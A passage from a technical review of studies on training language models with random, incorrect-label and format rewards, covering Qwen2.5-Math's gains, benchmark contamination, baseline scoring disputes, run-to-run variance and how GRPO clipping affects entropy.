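The gain from incorrect labels is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards, because the incorrect-label reward depends on what the model writes. The researchers used the wrong answers that the model itself gave most often as labels, so the model matched them regularly. If they had used arbitrary wrong numbers, the model would almost never have matched them, so nearly every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned almost nothing.

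Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the training label is 10. Of 16 responses, six answer 10, four answer 12, and six ramble without reaching an answer. The six that answer 10 get an advantage of about +1.29, and the other ten get about −0.77. Training makes the correct answer less likely on this problem, but it also makes rambling less likely. If the habit of finishing carries over to other problems and the preference for 10 does not, accuracy on the test can rise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had room to improve in this way because, before training, only 78.9% of its answers on MATH-500 were in a form that the checker could read.

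This is how an incorrect label could act partly like a format reward, as Shao and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that many of the labels are near misses, and the talk slides add that a few were variants of the correct answer that the automatic checker had failed to recognise. The 2025 version does not count the near misses or checking errors, so it is hard to tell how much each of the three effects mattered. All three could operate without code, which fits the result that incorrect labels still helped on MATH-500 when responses containing Python earned no reward.

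### Models that did not improve

Shao and colleagues trained eight other models with the same five rewards. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four were versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were versions of OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI releases along with its training data.

Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The OLMo models improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards. They stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards, except that the format and incorrect-label rewards made one of them worse. The Llama models also stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards in nearly all cases. Only the two Qwen2.5-Math models made large, clear gains from random rewards, and the smaller one took more than 100 steps to improve.

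The researchers also trained two Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Neither improved much under any reward, including the ground-truth reward, perhaps because the earlier training had already produced most of the available gains.

Shao and colleagues attribute the differences to what each model already tended to do. The table shows how often several models used code on MATH-500 before training, and how the forced Python opening changed their accuracy.

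| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change from forced Python opening (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | n/a | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −21.6 |
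| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −28.6 |

On this account, training that amplifies a model's existing habits will raise its score only if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-7B used code heavily but did worse with it. When its accuracy improved, 93.9% of the gain came from problems where it had switched from code to ordinary language. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo 2 with extra training on example responses, got worse under the format and incorrect-label rewards. When those rewards also required answers without Python, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. The 40.0% figure for this model's answers without code is based on only about ten answers, but the gains from discouraging code also suggest that it does better without it.

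A model can change while its score stays flat. MATH-500 can detect drift only if the drift affects mathematics, and a Llama model might have changed its tone, length or layout without changing how many answers it got right. Code use in OLMo2-7B-SFT could hardly have risen, because it started at 98%. Random rewards didn't improve Llama and OLMo models, which is good evidence that the accuracy gains don't generalise, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't drift.

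Shao and colleagues attributed the differences between model families to pretraining, but Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in many other ways. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead compared two saved copies of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a smaller mixture of better and more task-focused data. They trained both copies on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so any difference in the results had to come from the copies themselves.

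They repeated this 16 times and tested the copies on synthetic arithmetic problems. When trained on the later copy's responses, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. When trained on the earlier copy's responses, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The later copy gained more from both sets of responses, which supports the view that prior training determines how far a random reward can move a model. The results also show that OLMo models can improve under random rewards, at least on simple arithmetic. Individual runs varied widely, though. When trained on its own responses, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 57.0% in its best run, more than three times the average gain.

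## Do the results hold on clean tests, other models and repeated runs?

Most criticism of Shao and colleagues' study concerns the accuracy gains, which would mean little if the model had already seen the test problems or if its starting score was artificially low. The study also found that the model began writing Python in nearly all its answers. Neither objection undermines this finding, because the researchers counted code the same way before and after training.

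### Had the models seen the test problems?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's earlier training data. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them generate the rest. A model that was not trained on a problem is unlikely to reproduce the rest of it word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: problems completed exactly | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
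|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems from the truncated text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's score was 2.0%. Chen and colleagues add that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

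This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on much of MATH-500. Contamination also fits the smaller effect of random rewards on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But contamination alone does not guarantee a gain. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed a fifth of the MATH-500 problems exactly, yet it did not clearly improve under random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

To get problems that no model could have memorised, the researchers built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with between one and 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Many answers are long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

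reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1).

If the right answer is 10 and the model answers 10.5, the absolute error is 0.5 and the relative error is 0.05, so the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small, unreliable gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

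The researchers conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that random rewards do not reliably improve the kind of arithmetic in RandomCalculation. That test is new, but it also has a different type of problem from MATH-500, and the training problems changed along with it. Shao and colleagues' explanation could predict the same failure, because a habit of writing Python would probably not help much when the model still has to work out the decimals itself.

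The study also compared the wording of answers before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. After random-reward training, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation, so the answers differed more on the test where accuracy did not reliably improve. But an unchanged model can also word two answers differently, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the difference came from training.

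### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for a mechanism of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. During training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

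Next they copied internal activations from a model trained on spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and failed abruptly at layer 21. They conclude from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the recalled signal. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons, they could raise or lower accuracy on the benchmarks they considered contaminated.

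The neuron experiments are good evidence that these layers affect the gains. The evidence that the layers retrieve memorised answers is weaker, because the researchers assumed part of what they set out to show by treating any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. They also analysed MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because accuracy on it changed so much, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only about one of the benchmark's 272 problems exactly in the partial-question test. That test could miss answers the model had seen in another form, but it gives little reason to attribute the MinervaMath gain to memory.

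Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a clean control and found that spurious rewards produced a small gain on it. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and they tentatively attributed this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

The rising perplexity in Llama and OLMo means that a model can change under spurious rewards without becoming more accurate. But these measurements come from training on incorrect labels, so they are not evidence of drift under a purely random reward.

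### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the scores reported before training with those from official releases and standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under better test settings. They argue that changes such as a better prompt, a recommended sampling temperature or more careful extraction of answers could produce much of the reported improvement without any training.

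For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they prefer a starting score of 64.3% to Shao and colleagues' 49.4%. The table shows the gains recalculated from the higher starting score, assuming the final scores stay the same.

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% (points) | Gain from 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
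| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

This correction is probably too harsh, because it applies the better settings only to the untrained model. If those settings also raised the trained model's score, the gain from training would be larger than the last column shows. A fair comparison would test both models under the same range of settings. The Spurious Rewards team reports in a follow-up post that its results hold across several prompts, but the same post describes the placeholder text that raised accuracy without any training.

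*Reasoning or Memorization?* reaches a similar conclusion to Chandak and colleagues in a different way. It found that Qwen's chat template, which lays out the input as a dialogue, considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from adapting to the template. That would not make the model better at mathematics, but it is still a change in behaviour.

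The incorrect-label result is also weakened because a few of the labels were actually correct, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checkers. One of these, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), built labels from a model's wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were actually correct. When every label was wrong, MATH-500 accuracy after training was 9.0 points lower than after training on correct labels. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5.0 points, though in a different setup. With either gap, a model could still score higher than it did before training.

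### Do other models improve?

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's next family of models, used random rewards as a negative control. Scores did not improve, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had kept benchmark problems out of the training data. This is reasonable evidence, but a contaminated model can also fail to improve, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) drew rewards at random between 0 and 1 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved after training on mathematics, but after training on conversations it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.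 OLMo 3 models deteriorated in different ways with narrow and broad prompts. Because the two sets of prompts differed in size as well as subject, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either.

Mao and colleagues found that an OLMo 3 model could improve under random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They ran random-reward training eight times on each of several checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3-7B. The last checkpoint came from late in *mid-training*, the stage after main pretraining that uses a smaller, more task-focused mix of data. Its accuracy rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%. The two earlier checkpoints that had scored at least 15% before random-reward training both got worse on average.

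The test problems were new, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain, but the models may still have been familiar with problems of this type. Mid-training for OLMo 2, the earlier model family that Mao and colleagues studied in most detail, included material in the style of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

### Repeated runs often disagree

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that random rewards should leave average performance unchanged. Since every policy then has the same expected reward, the true gradient is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with four algorithms. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms designed to follow the true gradient more closely. It changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule. One GRPO run improved and another got worse, although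 only the random seed differed. (A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as which responses the model samples.)

Two GRPO runs gave opposite results, which shows that the random part of drift can be large enough to reverse the direction of the change. Two runs are too few to estimate the systematic part.

Mao and colleagues provide much better evidence on both parts, because they report the final score of each of their hundreds of random-reward runs. They trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on new arithmetic problems, with eight seeds for each.

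Across eight runs started from a checkpoint five billion tokens into mid-training, accuracy rose from 13.5% to an average of 40.3%. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. At a checkpoint eight billion tokens later, accuracy fell from 19.0% to an average of 7.3%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three. The average drift can therefore differ in sign between nearby checkpoints of the same model.

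High scores were often temporary. Of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints, 35 reached 50% in at least one test during training, but only 15 finished at 50% or higher. None of the 200 runs from earlier checkpoints did.

For the last checkpoint of SmolLM2, another model family in the study, all eight random-reward runs ended at or below 7.5%. Eight failed runs are too few to establish that a model cannot improve, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that succeed still extends to about 37%.

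### Why the best run is a poor guide to the average

Many of the study's figures show the best score from several seeds. Mao and colleagues note that the best score measures neither average performance nor the limit of what the model can do. The results for each seed show how much the best score can differ from the average.

| OLMo-2 training condition | Runs | Starting accuracy | Average final accuracy | Best final accuracy |
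|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, later copy trained on the earlier copy's responses | 16 | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Arithmetic, later copy trained on its own stored responses | 16 | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |
| Arithmetic, 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 8 | 19.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| Fact lookup, 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 8 | 55.0% | 18.2% | 81.0% |

The first two rows come from the experiment in which two OLMo 2 copies learned from identical responses and identical random rewards.

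The later copy's average gain of 4.5 points from the earlier copy's responses depends almost entirely on the run that reached 80.0%. All sixteen runs average 18.0%, but without that run the other fifteen average 13.9%, only about 0.4 points above the start. The later copy's 13.7-point gain from its own responses depends less on a single run. Without the best run, the average final score is still about 25.2%, or 11.7 points above the start.

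Fact lookup, in which a model answers questions about invented people and cities from facts in the prompt, is a more extreme case. With random rewards, average accuracy fell at all four mid-training checkpoints, although the best runs reached about 80% at three of them. Mao and colleagues describe a pattern similar to arithmetic, with larger gains at later checkpoints, but this is true only of the best runs.

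The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs. If each run has a 12.5% chance of a large gain, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.875ᴺ for N runs,

which is 66% for eight runs and 99% for 32. Finding one very good run among many is therefore compatible with an average effect of zero or less.

Choosing the best run also brings back information that the random reward was supposed to exclude, because identifying that run requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information, but they add that even one bit can be enough to choose between a very good model and a very poor one.

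Changes in how the models lay out their answers also make the scores harder to interpret. The main scoring rule checks several places for an answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. A stricter rule accepts only a number on its own line after "####", the format specified in the prompt. All 15 runs that ended at or above 50% under the main rule scored below 50% under the strict one, and 11 scored zero, because the models gave many right answers but few or none in the requested format.

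The main rule can also underrate an untrained model that answers a question and then starts writing another. When Mao and colleagues cut off these extra questions, one OLMo 3 checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53%. Some of the gains on new problems could therefore come from a model learning to stop after answering. Chandak and colleagues raised the same objection about Qwen.

### Training on meaningless text

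Mao and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt matter in training by varying the prompts used to train an OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training. In four conditions they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the fifth they replaced the entire prompt with random tokens. All runs used random rewards, and all tests used real arithmetic problems with the normal instruction. Accuracy before training was about 20.5%.

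| Training text | Instruction kept? | Runs | Average final accuracy | Best | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | Yes | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problems with words shuffled | Yes | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
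| Random tokens | No | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

A model could make large gains without training on any real problems, as long as the prompt contained the instruction. Without the instruction, accuracy hardly changed in any run. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The instruction made both large gains and large losses possible. With random tokens and the instruction, average accuracy was three points below the starting score, and twice as many runs ended at 5% or below as gained more than 10 points. Training on real arithmetic problems lowered the average even more. At this checkpoint, random rewards mainly increased the spread between runs.

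A plausible explanation is that the instruction led the model to write something like a solution even when there was nothing to solve. Chance updates would then alter the habits that the arithmetic test measures. Without the instruction, they would mostly alter responses to random tokens, which the test does not measure. The weights added for training were, on average, slightly larger in the runs without the instruction, so the stable scores do not mean those models were unchanged.

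In the random-token condition without the instruction, the researchers also left out digits and tokens containing words such as "solve" and "answer". Comparing it with the random-token condition that included the instruction therefore shows that some kind of task cue matters, but not which one.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Gupta and Joshi find agreement that a model's existing tendencies can produce gains even when the reward carries no information about correctness, and that benchmarks older than a model can make almost any reward look useful. They recommend that researchers test more than one model family, include random-reward and format-reward runs for comparison, use benchmarks published after the model's training data ends, check for contamination, and report the variation between seeds.

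Few studies check their results on clean tests, on other models and over repeated runs. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single seed. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination could undermine every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024.

They regard the cause of the gains as an open question, with three main possible explanations: clipping amplifies existing habits, the models memorised answers, or some models were stronger to begin with. The studies behind these explanations are hard to compare because they used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Mao and colleagues' results on new problems suggest that memorisation doesn't fully explain the gains, though it could still account for much of the gain on MATH-500.

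There is less dispute about whether behaviour changes. Even Oertell and colleagues, who argue that random rewards should have no average effect, saw GRPO change the model's accuracy considerably. The average direction of the change is much less certain. Mao and colleagues' repeated runs measured accuracy and answer format, so they do not show how consistently other behaviours, such as Qwen's shift to Python, would change in the same direction across seeds.

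## Why does a model change when its reward carries no information?

Repeated runs leave little doubt that GRPO can change a model under random rewards, although the direction often varies from run to run. Chance explains part of this, because individual updates are large even when their average is zero. But chance alone would not make a model change the same way in every run. Researchers have looked for a source of consistent change in GRPO's clipping rule, and they disagree about what the rule does.

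### Why random updates do not cancel

A coin toss gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so the expected update is zero too:

E[A × ∇log π(y)] = E[A] × E[∇log π(y)] = 0.

Here A is the advantage and ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely.

Individual updates are still about as large with a coin-toss reward as with an accurate one. Chen and colleagues calculate that the coin-toss advantages average about 0.97 in absolute value in groups of 16 responses. An accurate reward gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1 when half the responses are correct.

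In a group of 16 responses, ten of which use code, eight random rewards push for and against code equally on average. But the pushes cancel exactly only when five of the ten code responses earn a reward, which has a 39% chance of happening. In the other 61% of such groups, the update pushes code use up or down. For example, if six of the ten earn a reward, the advantages of the code responses add up to +2.

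The next group may push the other way, so code use follows a random walk. The typical distance of a random walk from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. This is easiest to calculate in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which probabilities can move freely without passing 0 or 1. If each training step shifts the log-odds of code by 0.05 in a random direction, the typical shift after 300 steps is

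0.05 × √300 ≈ 0.87.

Suppose each training step changes the log-odds that an answer contains code by 0.05, in a random direction. After 300 steps, a model that starts with code in 65% of its answers would typically end near 82% or near 44%. If all 300 steps went in the same direction, the log-odds would change by 15, enough to make code almost certain or almost absent.

The random walk slows down near the extremes. If 99% of responses contain code, there is an 85% chance that all 16 responses in a group contain it. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so such a group gives no net push for or against code. A behaviour that has drifted close to 0% or 100% may therefore stay there for a long time.

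The optimiser also matters. This training typically uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak signal does not necessarily produce a small change. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw large changes even when only one response in a thousand earned a reward.

A random walk explains why runs with different seeds give different results, but not why accuracy rose at all four non-zero reward probabilities in Shao and colleagues' experiments, unless that happened by chance.

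### How clipping could favour existing habits

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of responses. For every token it computes the ratio r between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. Training then maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2.

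When the advantage is positive, this expression increases with r until r reaches the upper clip at 1.2 and then stays flat, so the token's gradient stops raising its probability. When the advantage is negative, the gradient stops lowering the probability once r falls to the lower clip at 0.8. Updates from other tokens can still move r past either limit. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when r equals 1 for every token. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could act in the last seven.

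With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.10 stops gaining at 0.12. The upper clip never affects a token at 0.90, because its limit would be 1.08, and the same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Shao and colleagues argued from this that random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, because the upper clip allows likely tokens a larger absolute increase and unlikely tokens hit their limit sooner. Chen and colleagues formalise this argument.

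That argument covers only increases, but a coin toss penalises a token as often as it rewards it. The token at 0.90 can fall to 0.72 before the lower clip acts, so it has more room to fall than to rise. The bias is easier to see in log-odds, where random pushes up and down are equally large.

| Original probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Log-odds change to reach upper limit | Log-odds change to reach lower limit |
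|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 (impossible) | 0.72 | never reached | −1.25 |

When a token's probability is 0.50, the upper and lower clipping limits are equally far away. Below 0.50, the upper limit is closer, so clipping stops increases in the token's probability sooner than decreases. The reverse happens above 0.50. Over many random updates, common tokens should therefore gain a little probability on average, and rare tokens should lose a little. This calculation assumes each choice has only two options and ignores the effects of other tokens, so it suggests the direction of the change but not its size.

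A bias of this kind would fit Qwen2.5-Math-7B's shift to Python, since the model already used code in most of its answers. It would also fit the lack of a similar shift in a model that never used code before training.

### What clipping does to entropy

If clipping favours common tokens, it should lower policy entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For a set of options with probabilities p, the entropy is

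H = −Σ p log p.

Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a certain choice has zero.

According to a common approximation, one update changes entropy by minus the covariance between a response's log probability and its advantage. If a model's likely responses are usually correct, rewarding correctness makes them even more likely, which lowers entropy. Under a random reward the covariance is zero, so entropy should stay constant, but it changed in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They point out that the approximation omits clipping and smaller terms that depend on the square of the learning rate.

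Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the contribution of each clip. Under random rewards, the first-order effect that does not involve clipping disappears. For one of the two simplified update rules they analysed, the remaining change in entropy is proportional to

P_low × (S_low − H) − P_high × (S_high − H).

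P_low is the probability that the model picks a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit, and S_low is the average surprisal, −log p, of those tokens. P_high and S_high are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit. Entropy is the average surprisal of all tokens, so both brackets are positive if the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than usual. In that case, the lower clip raises entropy because it stops the probabilities of rare tokens from falling further, while the upper clip lowers entropy because it stops them from rising further.

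The tokens beyond the limits are not necessarily rare in every model. Park and colleagues prove that the signs hold with high probability after a single update from one sampled token, provided that one token dominates the distribution. For a small learning rate and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's, their formula requires the top token to have a probability of about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they found that the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions in a response, but not those where the model could plausibly continue in more than one way, such as whether to start writing a program. Those positions may matter most for behaviour.

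The proof also assumes that the model has separate parameters for every context, but neural networks share parameters across contexts. To test the result under realistic conditions, Park and colleagues made identical copies of partly trained Qwen2.5-3B models and gave each copy the same update with different clips enabled. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. Because these updates used correct rewards, they confirm the direction of each effect but not its size under random rewards.

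Park and colleagues also trained models on random rewards.

- Entropy fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three runs, when both limits were 0.2. The upper clip had the larger effect, possibly because its limit is closer for rare tokens.
- Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. Both effects remained when the researchers added a small KL penalty.
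- Entropy also fell with biased coins and with rewards drawn from a normal distribution.
- It fell in small Llama and OLMo models too.
- In a model with random initial parameters, which spreads probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, entropy varied by only about 0.00005 during training, even with limits as tight as 0.02.

Falling entropy suggests that Llama and OLMo models change under random rewards, even though their accuracy rarely improved in Shao and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues tested only the one-billion-parameter versions of these models. The randomly initialised model shows that the update rule alone does not produce the effect. The effect also depends on the lopsided token probabilities that pretraining creates.

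### What happens to entropy without clipping

Chen and colleagues calculated the smaller terms that a first-order analysis leaves out. For training without clipping, and for responses only one token long, the average change in entropy after an update is approximately

−η² × (1 − 2^(1−G)) / (2G) × Φ,

where η is the step size, G is the number of responses in a group, and Φ depends on how lopsided the policy is. With two options that have probabilities β and 1 − β,

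Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × log(β / (1 − β)).

Φ is positive when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average in that range. Outside it, Φ is negative and entropy rises on average.

A simple example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a random update moves the log-odds of one option up or down by 1, with equal chances. (Real steps are much smaller.)

| Starting probability | After a move up | After a move down | Average probability afterwards | Entropy before | Average entropy afterwards |
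|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.864 | 0.462 | 0.663 | 0.611 | 0.544 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.768 | 0.864 | 0.325 | 0.354 |

From a probability of 0.70, a move down can add only a little entropy because the policy's entropy is already close to its maximum of 0.693, while a move up removes a lot. From 0.90, a move down adds more entropy than a move up removes.

In both rows the average probability moves towards one half. An advantage that averages zero leaves the log-odds unchanged on average, but a step down in log-odds lowers a common option's probability by more than an equal step up raises it. Random rewards therefore have a small systematic effect on behaviour even without clipping, and in this two-option model that effect is the opposite of the bias expected from clipping.

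To see which case applies to a real model, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 500 training problems. They estimated that Φ was negative for 358 of the problems, so entropy should rise without clipping. In their random-reward runs, entropy did rise without clipping, and it fell with clipping. This agreement is encouraging, but 64 samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution over whole solutions, and the theorem covers only single-token responses.

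Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they removed the upper clip and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under correct rewards. They attribute the fall to the suppression of incorrect reasoning. An informative reward can thus reverse the direction of the change that clipping alone would produce.

### Do the accuracy gains depend on clipping?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and found no robust gain without it. Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with coin-toss rewards, both with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and fell in some of the runs with it.

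They then tried tighter limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% whatever the limit. If the upper clip were producing the gains, we might expect a tighter limit to change them.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping happens too rarely to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their runs, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Using these figures, they calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip.

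The factor of 17 is weak support for that conclusion, because it compares average absolute sizes. Under random rewards the unclipped part keeps changing sign and mostly cancels, while the correction might keep the same sign. If each training step combined a random move of size 17 with a steady move of size 1, then after 300 steps the random moves would typically add up to 17 × √300, or about 294, and the steady moves to 300. A small but consistent bias could therefore matter as much as the noise by the end of a run. We cannot tell from Chen and colleagues' calculation whether the clipping correction is that consistent. Their figure is also a minimum, and if the true ratio is larger, the bias would take longer to show.

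Another problem is that the calculation assumes every token always has a probability of at least one in a million. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, these minimums would add up to 15%, so no token could exceed 85%. Park and colleagues found that the top token had at least 90% at 78% of positions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training. If the minimum is one in ten million, the formula no longer guarantees that the unclipped part is larger.

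The training runs are better evidence than the bound. They show that accuracy can rise under random rewards without clipping. Clipping still affected the model's behaviour, since it reversed the direction in which entropy moved. Chen and colleagues tracked accuracy and entropy but not how often the model wrote Python, so their runs don't establish whether clipping caused the shift in Python use.

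Lower entropy does not reliably explain higher accuracy, although Park and colleagues suggested it might. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy rose and when it fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, entropy fell with clipping, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Park and colleagues also compared 15 combinations of clipping limits using correct rewards. Higher entropy went with a better chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

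### Can reward misalignment explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how a coin toss misassigns credit. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct. After subtracting the group's average reward, an accurate reward gives the correct responses a total of

n × (1 − n/G).

When a coin toss sets the reward, some incorrect responses get 1 and some correct ones get 0. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the amount by which the correct responses' total advantage (reward minus the group average) falls short of what accurate rewards would give. For a group of G responses, n of them correct, the damage has an average of n(G − n)/G and a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). In a group of 16 with 8 correct responses, the average is 4 and the variance is 1.

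| Correct responses | Total with accurate reward | Average damage from random reward | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The damage varies most when half the responses are correct. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw in training, where models that started at about 50% accuracy fluctuated more than models close to 70%.

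They further argue that stronger models are more likely to improve. Once more than half of a model's responses are correct, the average damage shrinks as accuracy rises. They also prove that less of this damage then comes from groups in which the incorrect responses that were rewarded outnumber the correct ones that weren't.

Reward misalignment can explain why some models' results vary more than others', but it doesn't explain why a strong model would improve on average. In every row of the table, the average damage equals the total that an accurate reward would have given the correct responses, which leaves them with an average of zero. The damage is smaller for a strong model only because that total is smaller. The formula is also symmetric, so the damage is the same for a model with 4 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 12.

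The experiments suggest that a model's strength may affect whether it improves under random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, improved under random rewards with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although it had improved slowly in Shao and colleagues' experiments. On the AIME training problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not.

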